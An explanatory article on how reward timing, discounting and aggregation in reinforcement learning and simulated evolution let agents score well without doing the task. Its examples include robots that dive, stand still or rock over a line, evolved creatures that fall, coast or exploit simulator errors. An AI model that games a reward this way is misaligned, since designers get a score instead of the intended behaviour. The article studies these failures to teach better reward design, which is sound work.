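# Rewarding sustained rather than momentary behaviour in reinforcement learning

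## What a reward term measures and how its timing matters

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Researchers have used it to teach simulated creatures to walk, robot arms to grasp objects and chat assistants to answer questions. In each case, somebody has to decide what the score measures and over what period. The score can depend on a single instant, such as how fast a robot is moving now or whether a user likes an answer when they first read it. It can also depend on a longer stretch of behaviour, such as how far the robot got in a minute or whether the user was still glad of the answer a week later.

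A program can often do what a reward term measures for a moment without doing the task. A robot that throws itself forwards briefly moves very fast, and a gripper that brushes against a block briefly touches it. If the reward gives those moments enough weight, training produces robots that throw themselves forwards. Arithmetic can mostly determine how much weight is enough, but a few terms need defining first.

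### Agents, rewards and returns

Researchers call the learner an agent. At each time step, the agent is in some state (for a walking robot, roughly the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action (a set of motor commands) and receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes this policy. Designers usually build the reward from several parts, called reward terms, such as a bonus for forward speed and a penalty for energy use. An episode is one run of the task, which ends with a success, a failure or a time limit.

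Training does not aim at the reward of any one step. It aims at the return, which is the total reward from the present step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, writes the return from step t as

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γ^k. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and if γ is 1, every reward in the episode counts equally. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task has no natural end. It also favours reaching a reward sooner. In Murphy's example, where γ is 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17.

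The reward hypothesis is the conjecture that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) lists three readings of "cumulative sum": the total over an episode, the discounted sum, and the average reward per step. The best behaviour can depend on which reading is used, so a designer still has to choose one.

### Reward hacking

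The reward used in training is nearly always a proxy for the true objective, which is what the designer wants. Reward hacking is scoring highly on the proxy while doing badly on the true objective. In *Specification gaming*, an essay from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. They add that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

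In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalised the idea by calling two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They proved that, across all policies (including those that act partly at random), every pair of reward functions is hackable unless both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. They note that the definition is strict, because two reward functions count as hackable even if training would never lead from the better policy to the worse one.

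Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic outscores one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although the second robot does twice as much good. If the reward counts two of the three rooms, no policy that simply cleans or skips each room can outscore another such policy that does more good. Roughly, a designer can safely leave things out of the reward if their combined value is no greater than that of any single thing included. The same reasoning applies to time. A reward that counts only the first second of a ten-second run omits the other nine, which will often matter more.

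### What a term measures and how the rewards combine

A designer chooses what each reward term measures and how to combine the resulting sequence of rewards into one score. These choices are separate but easily confused. A program could compute a momentary measure from a single instant or from the change between one step and the next, whereas a sustained measure depends on behaviour over a window, a cycle or a whole episode. To produce the score, the designer can, for instance, add up the rewards, take the largest or keep only the last.

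Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, leave the rewards alone and vary only the way of combining them. In a toy environment with three possible paths, the sum, the mean and the maximum did not agree on the best path. One of their alternatives to the usual return is a discounted maximum,

max(r₁, γ·r₂, γ²·r₃, …)

which has the same ingredients as the discounted sum but lets one large early reward settle the matter. Whatever follows the spike changes nothing unless it is bigger still, after discounting.

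Summing a momentary reward over many steps can largely capture behaviour over time. Forward speed, for example, is a momentary measure, but speed multiplied by the length of a step is the distance covered in that step, and these distances add up to the final position minus the starting position. An agent rewarded for its speed at every step, without discounting, therefore earns a total proportional to the net distance it moves forward. A momentary term can reward sustained behaviour, but the designer still has to work out when the sum favours a brief act.

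### A dive and a walk

In a hypothetical example, a designer wants a robot to walk. Its controller runs in steps of 0.1 seconds, and each episode lasts 10 seconds. One policy makes the robot dive, moving at 3 m/s for one second and then lying still. Another makes it walk at 0.5 m/s for the whole episode.

| Score | Dive | Walk |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 3 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Distance covered | 3 m | 5 m |
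| Mean speed over the last 5 s | 0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Discounted sum of speeds, γ = 0.9 | 19.5 | 5.0 |
| Discounted sum of speeds, γ = 0.99 | 28.7 | 31.7 |

The discounted figures come from the formula for a geometric series. A constant speed v held for n steps has a discounted sum of v × (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). The dive lasts 10 steps, so at γ = 0.9 it earns 3 × 6.51, or about 19.5. The walk lasts 100 steps but earns only 0.5 × 10.0, or about 5.0, because its later steps contribute almost nothing. At γ = 0.99 the dive earns 3 × 9.56, or about 28.7, and the walk earns 0.5 × 63.4, or about 31.7.

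The last two rows use the same robot and reward term and differ only in the discount factor, but they rank the policies in opposite orders. The ranking reverses at a discount factor of about 0.987. A designer who chose 0.98, a seemingly reasonable value, would be rewarding dives.

The dive can also outscore the walk without discounting. If the time limit were 5 seconds, the dive would cover 3 m and the walk 2.5 m; the walk needs 6 seconds to draw level. If the reward term were the square of speed, the undiscounted sums would be 90 for the dive and 25 for the walk. Averaging speed over the episode can also favour the dive. Many simulators use early termination, which means ending the episode as soon as the robot falls. If the dive's episode stops after one second, the robot's sum of speeds does not change, because its speed on the floor would have been zero, but its average speed per step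 is 3 m/s, compared with 0.5 m/s for the walk.

### How far ahead the discount factor reaches

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) treats a discount factor γ as an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. For the invented robot, a factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps, or one second, which is exactly how long the dive lasts. A factor of 0.99 gives 100 steps, or ten seconds. Murphy gives another interpretation, in which discounting by γ amounts to assuming a 1 − γ chance that the interaction will end at the next step. At 0.9, the robot is trained as if each tenth of a second had a one-in-ten chance of being its last, which makes diving reasonable.

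The horizon is set in steps, so its length in seconds is easy to change by accident. If an engineer shortens the controller's time step to 0.01 seconds and leaves the discount factor at 0.99, the horizon shrinks from ten seconds to one. The discounted sums become about 190 for the dive and 50 for the walk, so the dive again has the higher return even though the reward is unchanged.

Samiei and colleagues give two small examples in which the discount factor γ alone decides the best choice. In the first, an agent can take 10 immediately or wait four steps for 200, and waiting becomes the better choice once γ passes a value a little under 0.5. In the second, one branch pays 10 at once, and the other pays nothing, then 50, then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². That return exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range the agent discounts the 50 too heavily to wait for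 it, and above it the later loss offsets too much of the gain. Raising the discount factor part of the way can therefore make behaviour worse, if the agent begins to pursue the gain while still giving too little weight to the loss that follows.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that in episodic tasks, if one policy earns more than another without discounting, it also earns more under every discount factor above some threshold less than 1. For the dive and the walk, that threshold is the 0.987 given above. A related notion compares a policy with all its rivals. As *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, a policy is Blackwell optimal if it remains optimal for every discount factor from some threshold up to, but not including, 1.

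A designer can't work out the threshold in advance from either result, because it depends on how long the slow, steady behaviour takes to overtake the quick one, which is usually unknown before training. Choosing a discount factor very close to 1 to be safe can also make the agent perform worse. Samiei and colleagues had an agent collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid and tried ten discount factors, including 1. The agent collected most with a horizon of about 16 steps when the rewards lay in tight clusters, and about 32 steps when they were more spread out. Longer horizons did worse, even though performance was measured by how much the agent had collected by the end. The experiments used small grid worlds and lookup tables instead of neural networks, so the numbers won't carry over to a robot. But the results show why an engineer might pick a shorter horizon than the task seems to call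 for, since the agent may learn better with it.

### Four ways to score without doing the job

The simplest failure comes from scoring a run by its best instant, because one brief moment is then enough for a high score. Measured by peak speed, the dive scores six times as high as the walk. No discount factor changes this ranking, because both policies reach their top speed on the first step.

A reward can favour a burst of movement followed by nothing when the early part of the run dominates the summed score, whether through discounting, a short time limit or a term that grows too fast with speed. The dive at γ = 0.9 is a clear example. Designers can raise the discount factor, lengthen the episode, or score only the later part of the run. Scoring only the later part can still reward a dive if the robot delays it. The mean speed over the last five seconds is 0 for the original dive and 0.5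 m/s for the walk, but a robot that lies still for nine seconds and dives in the tenth covers 3 m in that window, for a mean of 0.6 m/s, and beats the walker. Scoring the lowest speed in the window would prevent this, but it would also penalise a walker for a single stumble.

A third failure is a repeatable event without progress. Suppose the designer puts a line on the floor at every metre and pays 1 whenever the robot crosses a line going forwards. The walker crosses a line every two seconds and earns 5. Another robot walks to the first line and then rocks back and forth over it, a quarter of a metre each way, crossing it forwards once a second. It earns 9 and finishes one metre from where it started. Here patience is no cure at all. The rocking robot earns a reward at every moment when the walker earns one, and four more in between, so it comes out ahead at any discount factor above zero.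 The fault is in what counts as an event. (One known remedy is potential-based shaping, which pays the discounted change in a fixed score attached to states, so that stepping back costs what stepping forward earned.)

The fourth failure, an average that hides the robots left behind, can occur only with more than one robot. If ten robots all walk at 0.5 m/s, their average speed is 0.5 m/s. If one gets stuck in a corner and the other nine walk at 0.6 m/s because it is out of their way, the average rises to 0.54 m/s. A longer window does not help here either, because the average can stay at 0.54 m/s even if the tenth robot is stuck all day.

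### Why a reward about the past needs memory

Designers often want sustained measures but don't use them everywhere, partly for a technical reason. Standard methods assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, or on the latest transition. A reward based on mean speed over the last five seconds breaks this assumption because it is history-dependent, or non-Markovian. Two robots can have the same posture and speed but be due different rewards because one has been walking steadily and the other has just got up off the floor. An agent that sees only its current posture and speed cannot tell these situations apart, so its estimate of what comes next averages over both.

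The agent needs the history as well as the program that computes the reward, because the best action can depend on what happened earlier. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-step example in which the goal is to maximise the smaller of two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 by chance. In the second step, the agent can take a gamble that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. After a first reward of 1, the gamble gives an expected minimum of 0.7 and is worth taking. After a first reward of −1, the minimum can't rise above −1 and the gamble lowers its expected value to −1.1, so the agent should choose the other action. Without a record of the first reward, the agent can't tell which case it is in.

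Their general remedy is to add the missing record to the state and reward the change in the overall score at each step. To maximise peak speed, for example, the state includes the highest speed so far, and at each step the robot receives only the amount by which it exceeds that speed. These rewards add up to the peak speed. The diving robot receives 3 at the first step and 0 at every later step. A maximum over a run can therefore become an ordinary sum if the state includes the right record, so the division between what a term measures and how the rewards combine is not fixed.

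Sometimes the peak is the right thing to measure. Nägele and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft while keeping its top speed low, reasoning that a brief excess could overheat a real one. They penalised one group of agents for the highest speed reached and another for the square of speed at every step. The first group found a better trade-off between landing well and staying slow. The concern was a momentary event, so the peak was a better proxy for it than a sum over the whole descent.

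The amount of memory needed varies with the measure. A maximum or minimum takes one extra number, and a mean takes two (a running total and a count). A five-second window at 0.1-second steps takes about fifty past positions. Storing every past reward always works in principle, but the state then grows with the length of the run, which makes learning harder. When the relevant history is a series of stages, such as grasping a part, lifting it and holding it in place, a reward machine can track them instead. A reward machine is a small automaton that records how far the task has progressed and sets the reward accordingly.

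## Evolved creatures that fell over instead of walking

In simulated evolution, a program generates a population of candidates, tests each one, keeps the best, makes altered copies of them and repeats the process. Karl Sims's four-minute video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) showed creatures made of rectangular blocks that could swim, walk, jump, follow a light or compete for a green cube. Their bodies and movements evolved, but Sims chose the scores used to select them. An early score for moving over land produced creatures that fell over instead of walking.

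### One score for a whole life

Each creature had a genetic description, from which the program grew both its body and its "brain", a network of simple computing units that drove the joints. A typical population had 300 creatures. The program ran each one in a virtual world for about ten simulated seconds and then gave it a single fitness score. The best fifth survived, and their offspring filled the other 240 places, with the fittest parents producing the most. About 40% of the offspring were mutated copies of one parent, and the rest combined two parents. Sims ran each evolution for 50 to 100 generations.

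Unlike agents in reinforcement learning, Sims's creatures received no reward at each step, and the wiring of their brains stayed the same throughout the test. Selection depended only on the final score, so fitness corresponds to the return rather than the reward. This removes much of the difficulty with history-dependent rewards, because the score can be calculated from the whole run. Sims could therefore use maxima, averages and weighted windows.

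The design problem is otherwise the same, since somebody has to find a measure that is highest for the behaviour they want. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, gives the example of evolving a stable gait for a legged robot by measuring how far it walks before it falls. Sims's version was harder in one respect, because his creatures could also evolve new bodies, including taller ones, whereas the robot's body is fixed and only its controller evolves.

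### Turning height into speed

Lehman and colleagues report that in the first attempts to evolve walking, fitness was a creature's average ground velocity over its ten-second lifetime. Sims had hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snakelike motions, but they became tall and rigid. When the simulation started they fell over, converting the potential energy of their height into speed. Some somersaulted as they fell, which kept them moving forwards for longer.

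Averaging speed over the whole test did not prevent this, because every test lasted ten seconds and dividing distance by the same time did not change the creatures' ranking. As with the dive and the walk, only distance counted, and lying on the floor afterwards did not lower a creature's score.

A hypothetical rigid pole 4 m tall, with its weight spread evenly, topples about its foot during a 10-second test. Its centre of mass moves 2 m horizontally, an average of 0.2 m/s. A creature that shuffles steadily at 0.15 m/s covers only 1.5 m in the same time, so it scores lower. If the pole could tumble end over end once more, its centre of mass would finish 6 m from where it began.

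In a 20-second test, the shuffler would travel 3 m and beat the falling pole's 2 m, but an 8 m pole would beat the shuffler. A longer test therefore raises the height a creature needs to win by falling, and creatures can evolve to be taller. The competition in the first generations is also much weaker than a steady shuffler, because most random bodies with random brains barely move. Falling needs no coordination, so creatures can do it from the first generation.

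Sims co-wrote the collection, so the story is first-hand, but it includes no heights, speeds or number of runs that went this way. The collection is also a poor guide to how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions partly for being surprising. Sims does mention a reel of "bloopers" showing unexpected methods of cheating, so there were evidently several.

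### Letting the body settle first

To stop creatures from falling instead of walking, Sims removed their stored energy before scoring began. The program first ran the simulation with no friction and no muscle forces until the height of the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum. Without friction, the feet of a leaning body slide out from under it, and without muscle forces it cannot hold itself up, so most bodies that could have fallen during the test had already fallen. The program then switched the muscles on and measured speed, ignoring vertical movement.

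The fix changes the starting conditions and keeps the same measure of speed. This seems right for this exploit, because the problem was a one-off supply of energy that the body started with. After settling, a creature had to rely mostly on its muscles to move, and the walkers that evolved under this rule did move under their own power. Some shuffled or hobbled, some crept like inchworms, some rocked themselves forwards by wagging a limb in the air, and a few hopped.

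Letting bodies settle first did not eliminate falling. A body settles only into the nearest stable position, so a tower with a broad flat base would stay standing and could still kick itself over later. In the contests for the green cube, Sims let the bodies settle beforehand and also made taller creatures start further back to discourage them from toppling onto the cube. Some contestants still reached it by stretching out while falling forwards. That is arguably a fair tactic in a contest to reach a cube, but it shows that settling limits the reward from falling without removing it.

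### Making one push lose

Swimming needed different remedies. Sims simulated water by switching off gravity and adding a drag force, so creatures could not fall. They could instead swim in circles, or push once at the start and coast.

To discourage circling, Sims rewarded creatures for their maximum distance from the starting point. A creature that circles for the whole test never gets further away than the width of its circle, however fast it swims. This measure doesn't discourage coasting, because the maximum never goes down and a swimmer keeps full credit for one good push. To discourage coasting, Sims gave more weight to velocities in the final phase of the test.

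The extra weight needed depends on the swimmers. Suppose one pushes off at 2 m/s and drag cuts its speed by a factor of e (about 2.7) every second, while another paddles steadily at 0.15 m/s.

| Distance in a ten-second test | One push | Steady paddling |
|---|---|---|
| First five seconds | 1.99 m | 0.75 m |
| Last five seconds | 0.01 m | 0.75 m |
| Total, both halves equal | 2.00 m | 1.50 m |
| Total, last half counted three times | 2.03 m | 3.00 m |

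The ranking reverses once the second half counts about 1.7 times as much as the first. The same weighting would have helped discourage early falls on land, though Sims describes it only for swimming.

A creature could save its push for the end, like the robot that delays its dive. With the second half counted three times, a swimmer that waited five seconds before pushing would score nearly 6 m. Another of Sims's rules, which he introduced only to save computing time, would have made this difficult. His program monitored each test and stopped any creature that was not moving at all or was doing somewhat worse than the weakest survivor of the previous generation. It would probably have stopped a motionless creature before the creature could push.

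### When the right ranking is not enough

Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000. Their paper, *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, is the best check on how well the swimming remedies work. When they scored creatures only by how far the centre of mass had moved, they often got swimmers that gave one thrust and drifted to a halt. Giving more weight to the late phase helped, but populations still got stuck with these swimmers fairly often.

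They attribute this to how evolution searches. A creature that pushes once needs only to beat its rivals, and in the early generations almost none of them can swim. In the example above, a random creature that drifts at 0.01 m/s scores 0.2 m under the weighted rule, a tenth of the single push's score. The pushers take over the population, and there may be no small mutation that turns one push into a repeated stroke. Steady paddling would score higher, but it doesn't appear. A designer can therefore choose a score that ranks steady paddling above a single push and still get creatures that push once.

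Measuring position also caused problems. Some creatures began the test folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved their centre of mass even though they hadn't swum anywhere. Taylor and Massey experimented with scoring the distance moved by whichever body part had moved least. This should give a low score to a creature that unfolds but leaves part of its body near where it started, although they do not report how well it worked.

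They also tried tests of between 10 and 50 simulated seconds and concluded that no length was safe, because they could not be sure a creature would carry on afterwards. Longer tests gave them more confidence but took more computing time, and each run had to test hundreds of creatures over dozens of generations. They thought more careful scores could presumably catch every unwanted trick, but this went against their reason for using evolution, which was to get creatures from a simple description of the behaviour. Simple scores did sometimes work, producing snakelike and corkscrewing swimmers.

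No choice of measurement window prevents an exploit that lasts for the whole test. Lehman and colleagues describe swimmers in Sims's early simulations that twitched small body parts very quickly. The simulator accumulated errors during fast motion, which pushed the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds. In later work by Nick Cheney and colleagues, soft-bodied robots shrank to a few cells, which made the simulator take coarser time steps. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, the simulator pushed them out again, and the robots vibrated across the floor. This was sustained locomotion by any measure of distance or time, so the researchers had to repair the physics.

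### Jumpers that never jumped

Peter Krčah, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, later used a different simulator to breed creatures to jump as high as possible. Lehman and colleagues report that he first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it also produced tall towers that stood still, because the score included a creature's starting height.

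Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A tower that stood still now earned nothing for its height. Some of the new creatures were still extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot, which was the block being scored, swung into the air.

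Sims had scored jumping slightly differently, by the maximum height of the creature's lowest part, and offered the average height of that part over the test as an alternative. If "lowest part" means whichever part is lowest at each moment, a creature scores only while all of it is off the ground. The table below compares these scores, in centimetres, for three invented creatures in a ten-second test. The jumper is 15 cm tall and makes one 7 cm jump. The tower is 70 cm tall and stands still. The pole is also 70 cm tall, with nearly all its weight in a small head. It kicks off at the start, and its foot swings up through a quarter turn every 0.2 seconds while the head drops.

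| Score | Jumper | Tower | Pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak height of centre of gravity | 14.5 | 35 | 70 |
| Average height of centre of gravity | 7.6 | 35 | 1.8 |
| Peak height of the block that began lowest | 7 | 0 | 76 |
| Peak height of whichever part is lowest | 7 | 0 | 50 |
| Average height of whichever part is lowest | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Peak rise in centre of gravity | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Sims's score stops the towers because he measured the height of the creature's lowest part, and it does so with either the average or the maximum. Averaging alone would not have stopped them. Averaging the height of the centre of gravity widens the tower's lead over the jumper, because the tower is at its full height for the entire test and the jumper is in the air for a quarter of a second.

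Averaging is only a partial defence against the pole. When the pole's foot swings up level with its falling head, the whole pole is briefly in the air, and its lowest part is 50 cm off the ground. Averaging over ten seconds reduces this to 0.9 cm, but it reduces the height of a single jump even more. The jumper would need about eight jumps during the test to match the pole, and more to match a taller one. The pole would score much lower if it swung more slowly, and the anecdote doesn't describe the motion of Krčah's creatures in enough detail to tell whether they would have survived selection under Sims's score.

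The average also changes the task, because it favours a creature that makes many small hops over one that makes a single high jump, and Krčah wanted height. A jump is momentary, so its peak is reasonable to score, as was the top speed of Nägele and colleagues' spacecraft. Krčah's scores went wrong because they measured the height of something that could already be high, or could rise, without a jump.

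Scoring the rise in the centre of gravity above its starting height would have ranked all three invented creatures correctly. But the trick that Taylor and Massey saw in water would probably have appeared here too, since a creature that starts folded flat can raise its centre of gravity by standing up, without leaving the ground. Measuring the rise from take-off would fix this. The scoring program would only have to record the height of the centre of gravity when the last part of the body left the floor.

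## Simulated walkers that lunge and then fall

Sims scored each creature once, at the end of its test. The standard simulated walkers of the past decade instead reward the agent at every step, usually mainly for forward speed. This helps learning because the agent finds out almost immediately whether a movement worked, but it also rewards a lunge immediately.

### What Hopper and HalfCheetah reward

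Hopper is a one-legged figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot. HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner. Both belong to Gymnasium, a free collection of test environments maintained by the Farama Foundation, and both run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation gives the reward at each step as

1 + v − 0.001·‖a‖²

Here v is the forward speed in metres per second and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared motor commands, which is a penalty on control effort. The 1 is a bonus for staying upright, which means keeping the torso above 0.7 m and within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of vertical. The episode ends as soon as the robot breaks either condition. Otherwise it lasts 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds, or eight seconds.

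HalfCheetah has a simpler reward, v − 0.1·‖a‖². According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation, it has no upright bonus, and every episode runs for the full 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds.

A Hopper earns 125 points for each metre it travels, however fast it goes, because speeds add up to distance. It also earns 125 for each second it stays upright. The control cost can't exceed 0.003 per step, so it hardly matters. A Hopper that stands still for the whole episode earns almost 1,000 points. The documentation lists a reward threshold of 3,800, which requires an average speed of about 2.8 m/s.

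### A dive for a burst of speed

In *The Walking Robot Problem*, a tutorial video from the software company MathWorks, Douglas (2019) trained a simulated two-legged robot with six motors. He began by rewarding only forward velocity. The robot dived forward for a burst of speed, fell over and got almost nowhere.

Douglas then added reward terms one at a time. With a reward for staying on its feet longer, the robot hopped before it fell. With a reward for keeping its body near standing height, it walked, but it jittered and dragged its right leg. He added a penalty for motor effort, which made the robot use its legs more evenly, and a reward for staying close to a straight line. Training with all the terms took about 3,500 simulations.

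Douglas says that he changed the velocity reward because training was slow, and that the robot might eventually have got further with it. A robot that walks for the whole episode covers more ground than one that dives, so walking may well have been the better policy even under the velocity reward.

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, ran several learning algorithms on a simulated two-legged walker whose reward was forward speed minus a small penalty for control effort. Policies trained with REINFORCE, an old and simple algorithm, tended to jump forward and fall over. REINFORCE averaged 506.5 points over all of training, while TNPG and TRPO, two algorithms that limit how much the policy can change in one update, averaged 1,382.6 and 1,193.8.

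### Telling a bad reward from a stuck learner

A walker may dive because diving earns the most reward, in which case the reward (or the way the rewards combine) is at fault. Or walking may earn more, but the learner is stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. The second explanation seems to fit Duan and colleagues' walker, since other algorithms earned more than twice as much with the same reward.

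Scoring a dive and a competent walk with the exact reward, discount factor and time limit used in training shows which one the training setup favours. The walking policy can come from another algorithm or a hand-written controller, since it is needed only for the comparison. If the walk scores higher, a better learner could fix the problem without any change to the reward, but if the dive scores higher, a better learner will just find the dive more reliably. The discount factor has to match because changing it alone can reverse the ranking, as in the earlier example.

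Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, found a case where the dive really was the better policy. They trained Hopper with two versions of one algorithm. In the usual version, a fall ended the episode. In the other, experience was an unbroken stream, so when the robot fell, the simulator stood it up and the rewards continued. In most runs, the second version earned more reward per step than the first, but less than 1,000 points between resets, which is worse than standing still. The robot was repeatedly diving, falling and being reset without penalty.

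To see why this helps, suppose a Hopper can either hop steadily at 2 m/s or dive at 3 m/s for 50 steps and then fall.

| | Steady hop | Repeated dives |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 3 | about 4 |
| Total before a fall or the 1,000-step limit | 3,000 | about 200 |

If a fall ends the episode, hopping earns much more reward than diving. If the simulator instead stands the robot back up instantly and without penalty, the relevant measure is reward per step, and diving earns more. But if standing the robot up took just 17 steps (0.14 seconds) with no reward, diving would earn less than hopping.

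Farrahi and Mahmood corrected the reward by removing the constant bonus and subtracting 500 points per fall. The continuing version then did as well as the usual one, even when they scored both with the original reward. They used smaller penalties for other robots, subtracting 100 points for the two-legged Walker2d and 50 for Humanoid and the four-legged Ant.

The penalty has to exceed the extra speed multiplied by the length of the dive. In the invented example that is 1 × 50, or 50 points. With a penalty of 10, diving would still score higher, at about 3.8 points per step.

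In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) subtracted 10 points per reset on similar robots. Their agents earned more reward per step than agents trained in ordinary episodes, and did so by resetting more often. Wan and colleagues argue that a robot can do better overall by learning when to fall than by always avoiding falls. That seems reasonable if the penalty reflects how bad a fall is, but a designer who wants a walking robot probably considers falls much worse than that. They also found that raising the penalty reduced the number of resets and sometimes increased the overall reward, so a larger penalty can help the agent learn as well as change its goal.

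### Paying the robot to stay upright

A robot that falls early loses many points because it misses the upright bonus for the rest of the episode. However, a robot that stands still also receives the bonus. The next table gives total points, ignoring the control cost, for five invented behaviours in an episode that ends after 1,000 steps or when the robot falls.

| Behaviour | No bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 5 |
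|---|---|---|---|
| Dive: 3 m/s for 50 steps | 150 | 200 | 400 |
| First attempt at a gait: 0.5 m/s for 150 steps | 75 | 225 | 825 |
| Half-learned gait: 1 m/s for 400 steps | 400 | 800 | 2,400 |
| Standing still | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Steady gait: 2 m/s throughout | 2,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |

The steady gait earns the most in every column, so none of these bonuses makes diving or standing the best policy. The bonus does change the path a learner has to take to reach the steady gait. Without a bonus, a first attempt at a gait earns less than a dive, so training pushes the robot towards diving. With a bonus of 1, the first attempt earns more than the dive, but a robot that has learned to stand loses points by trying to walk at 1 m/s unless it stays up for at least 500 steps. With a bonus of 5, it has to stay up for more than 830.

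Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, found much the same pattern in a different simulator, Bullet. They trained a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then tested every policy without the bonus so that the scores were comparable. The default of 1 did by far the best. The robot tended to fall forward when the bonus was too small, and it balanced without taking a step when the bonus was too large.

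They saw the robot stand still more often when the policy set target joint angles instead of torques, because one fixed set of angles is enough to hold a pose. To address this, they started training from a wide range of postures and returned to the normal starting pose once the robot had a basic gait.

A bonus can also make standing the best policy if the robot has no reliable gait. Suppose the robot has a 1-in-500 chance of falling at each step of the 2 m/s gait, so it lasts about 432 steps on average. Walking then earns about 1,300 points with a bonus of 1, which is still more than standing earns, but with a bonus of 5 it earns about 3,000, compared with 5,000 for standing.

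Standing still can be hard to spot from scores alone. *Accelerate Reinforcement Learning with PID Controllers in the Pendulum Simulations* (2022) includes a Hopper agent that averaged 989 points and seemed to have learned to do nothing. In an older version of these environments, the Humanoid robot earned 5 points per step for not falling. Mania, Guy and Recht pointed out in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) that it could therefore collect nearly 5,000 points by standing, and more than 5,000 if it also fell forward at the end. Other researchers had treated scores of 2,500 or 5,280 as signs of success.

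Mania and colleagues' method, which makes random changes to a simple policy and keeps what works, repeatedly produced simulated robots that stood still for a thousand steps. When they subtracted the survival bonus during training and restored it for evaluation, the method reached average scores above 11,500 on Humanoid. Reda and colleagues, however, concluded that the bonus was necessary.

The two groups used different robots and simulators, but their different learning algorithms may be the main reason they disagree. Mania and colleagues suspected that the bonus was there to help policies that choose actions partly at random, since those keep moving anyway. Their own policies had no such randomness. Reda and colleagues tested only one algorithm and warned that others might respond differently. The same bonus can help one algorithm learn and leave another stuck with a poor policy, even though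 the best policy is the same for both.

Current environments still include the bonus. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, announcing the current versions, describes a correction to it. Earlier versions gave the bonus even on steps when the robot was unhealthy. By default an unhealthy robot's episode ends at once, so the error added only one step's bonus per fall, but the developers report faster learning without it.

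A newer design rewards the movement directly. *Habitats* (2026) evolves reward programs, including one that rewarded Hopper for jumping high on the spot. Its bonus grew with the square of the height above a standing threshold, so jumping earned more reward than standing tall. The bonus dropped to zero if the torso tilted too far.

### Ending the episode at a fall

Early termination reduces a diving robot's speed reward only if the robot could have kept moving on the floor. If the diving Hopper could drag itself at 0.6 m/s for the other 950 steps, it would earn 570 points on top of its 150, and the total of 720 would be more than the half-learned gait earns without a bonus. Ending the episode early removes those 570 points. Another reward program in *Habitats* used a minimum torso height in this way, to stop a bounding Hopper from dragging itself or collapsing.

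The allowed height range has to suit the robot. In the Farama Foundation's announcement, the allowed range is 0.48 to 0.68 m for the ANYmal B, a four-legged robot, and 0.195 to 0.75 m for the Go1, a smaller one. With the Go1's range, an ANYmal B could sink most of the way to the ground and still count as healthy.

Termination can also backfire, because its effect depends on the rewards the robot would otherwise have received. Ending the episode at a fall discourages falling if those rewards are positive, but encourages it if they're negative. For example, HalfCheetah's control cost can reach 0.6 per step when all six motors run at full power. At that rate, a robot thrashing on the spot early in training would lose 600 points over a 1,000-step episode. If a designer added a rule that ended the episode at a fall, the same robot could limit its loss to 30 points by falling after 50 steps. An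 upright bonus larger than the control cost would remove that incentive.

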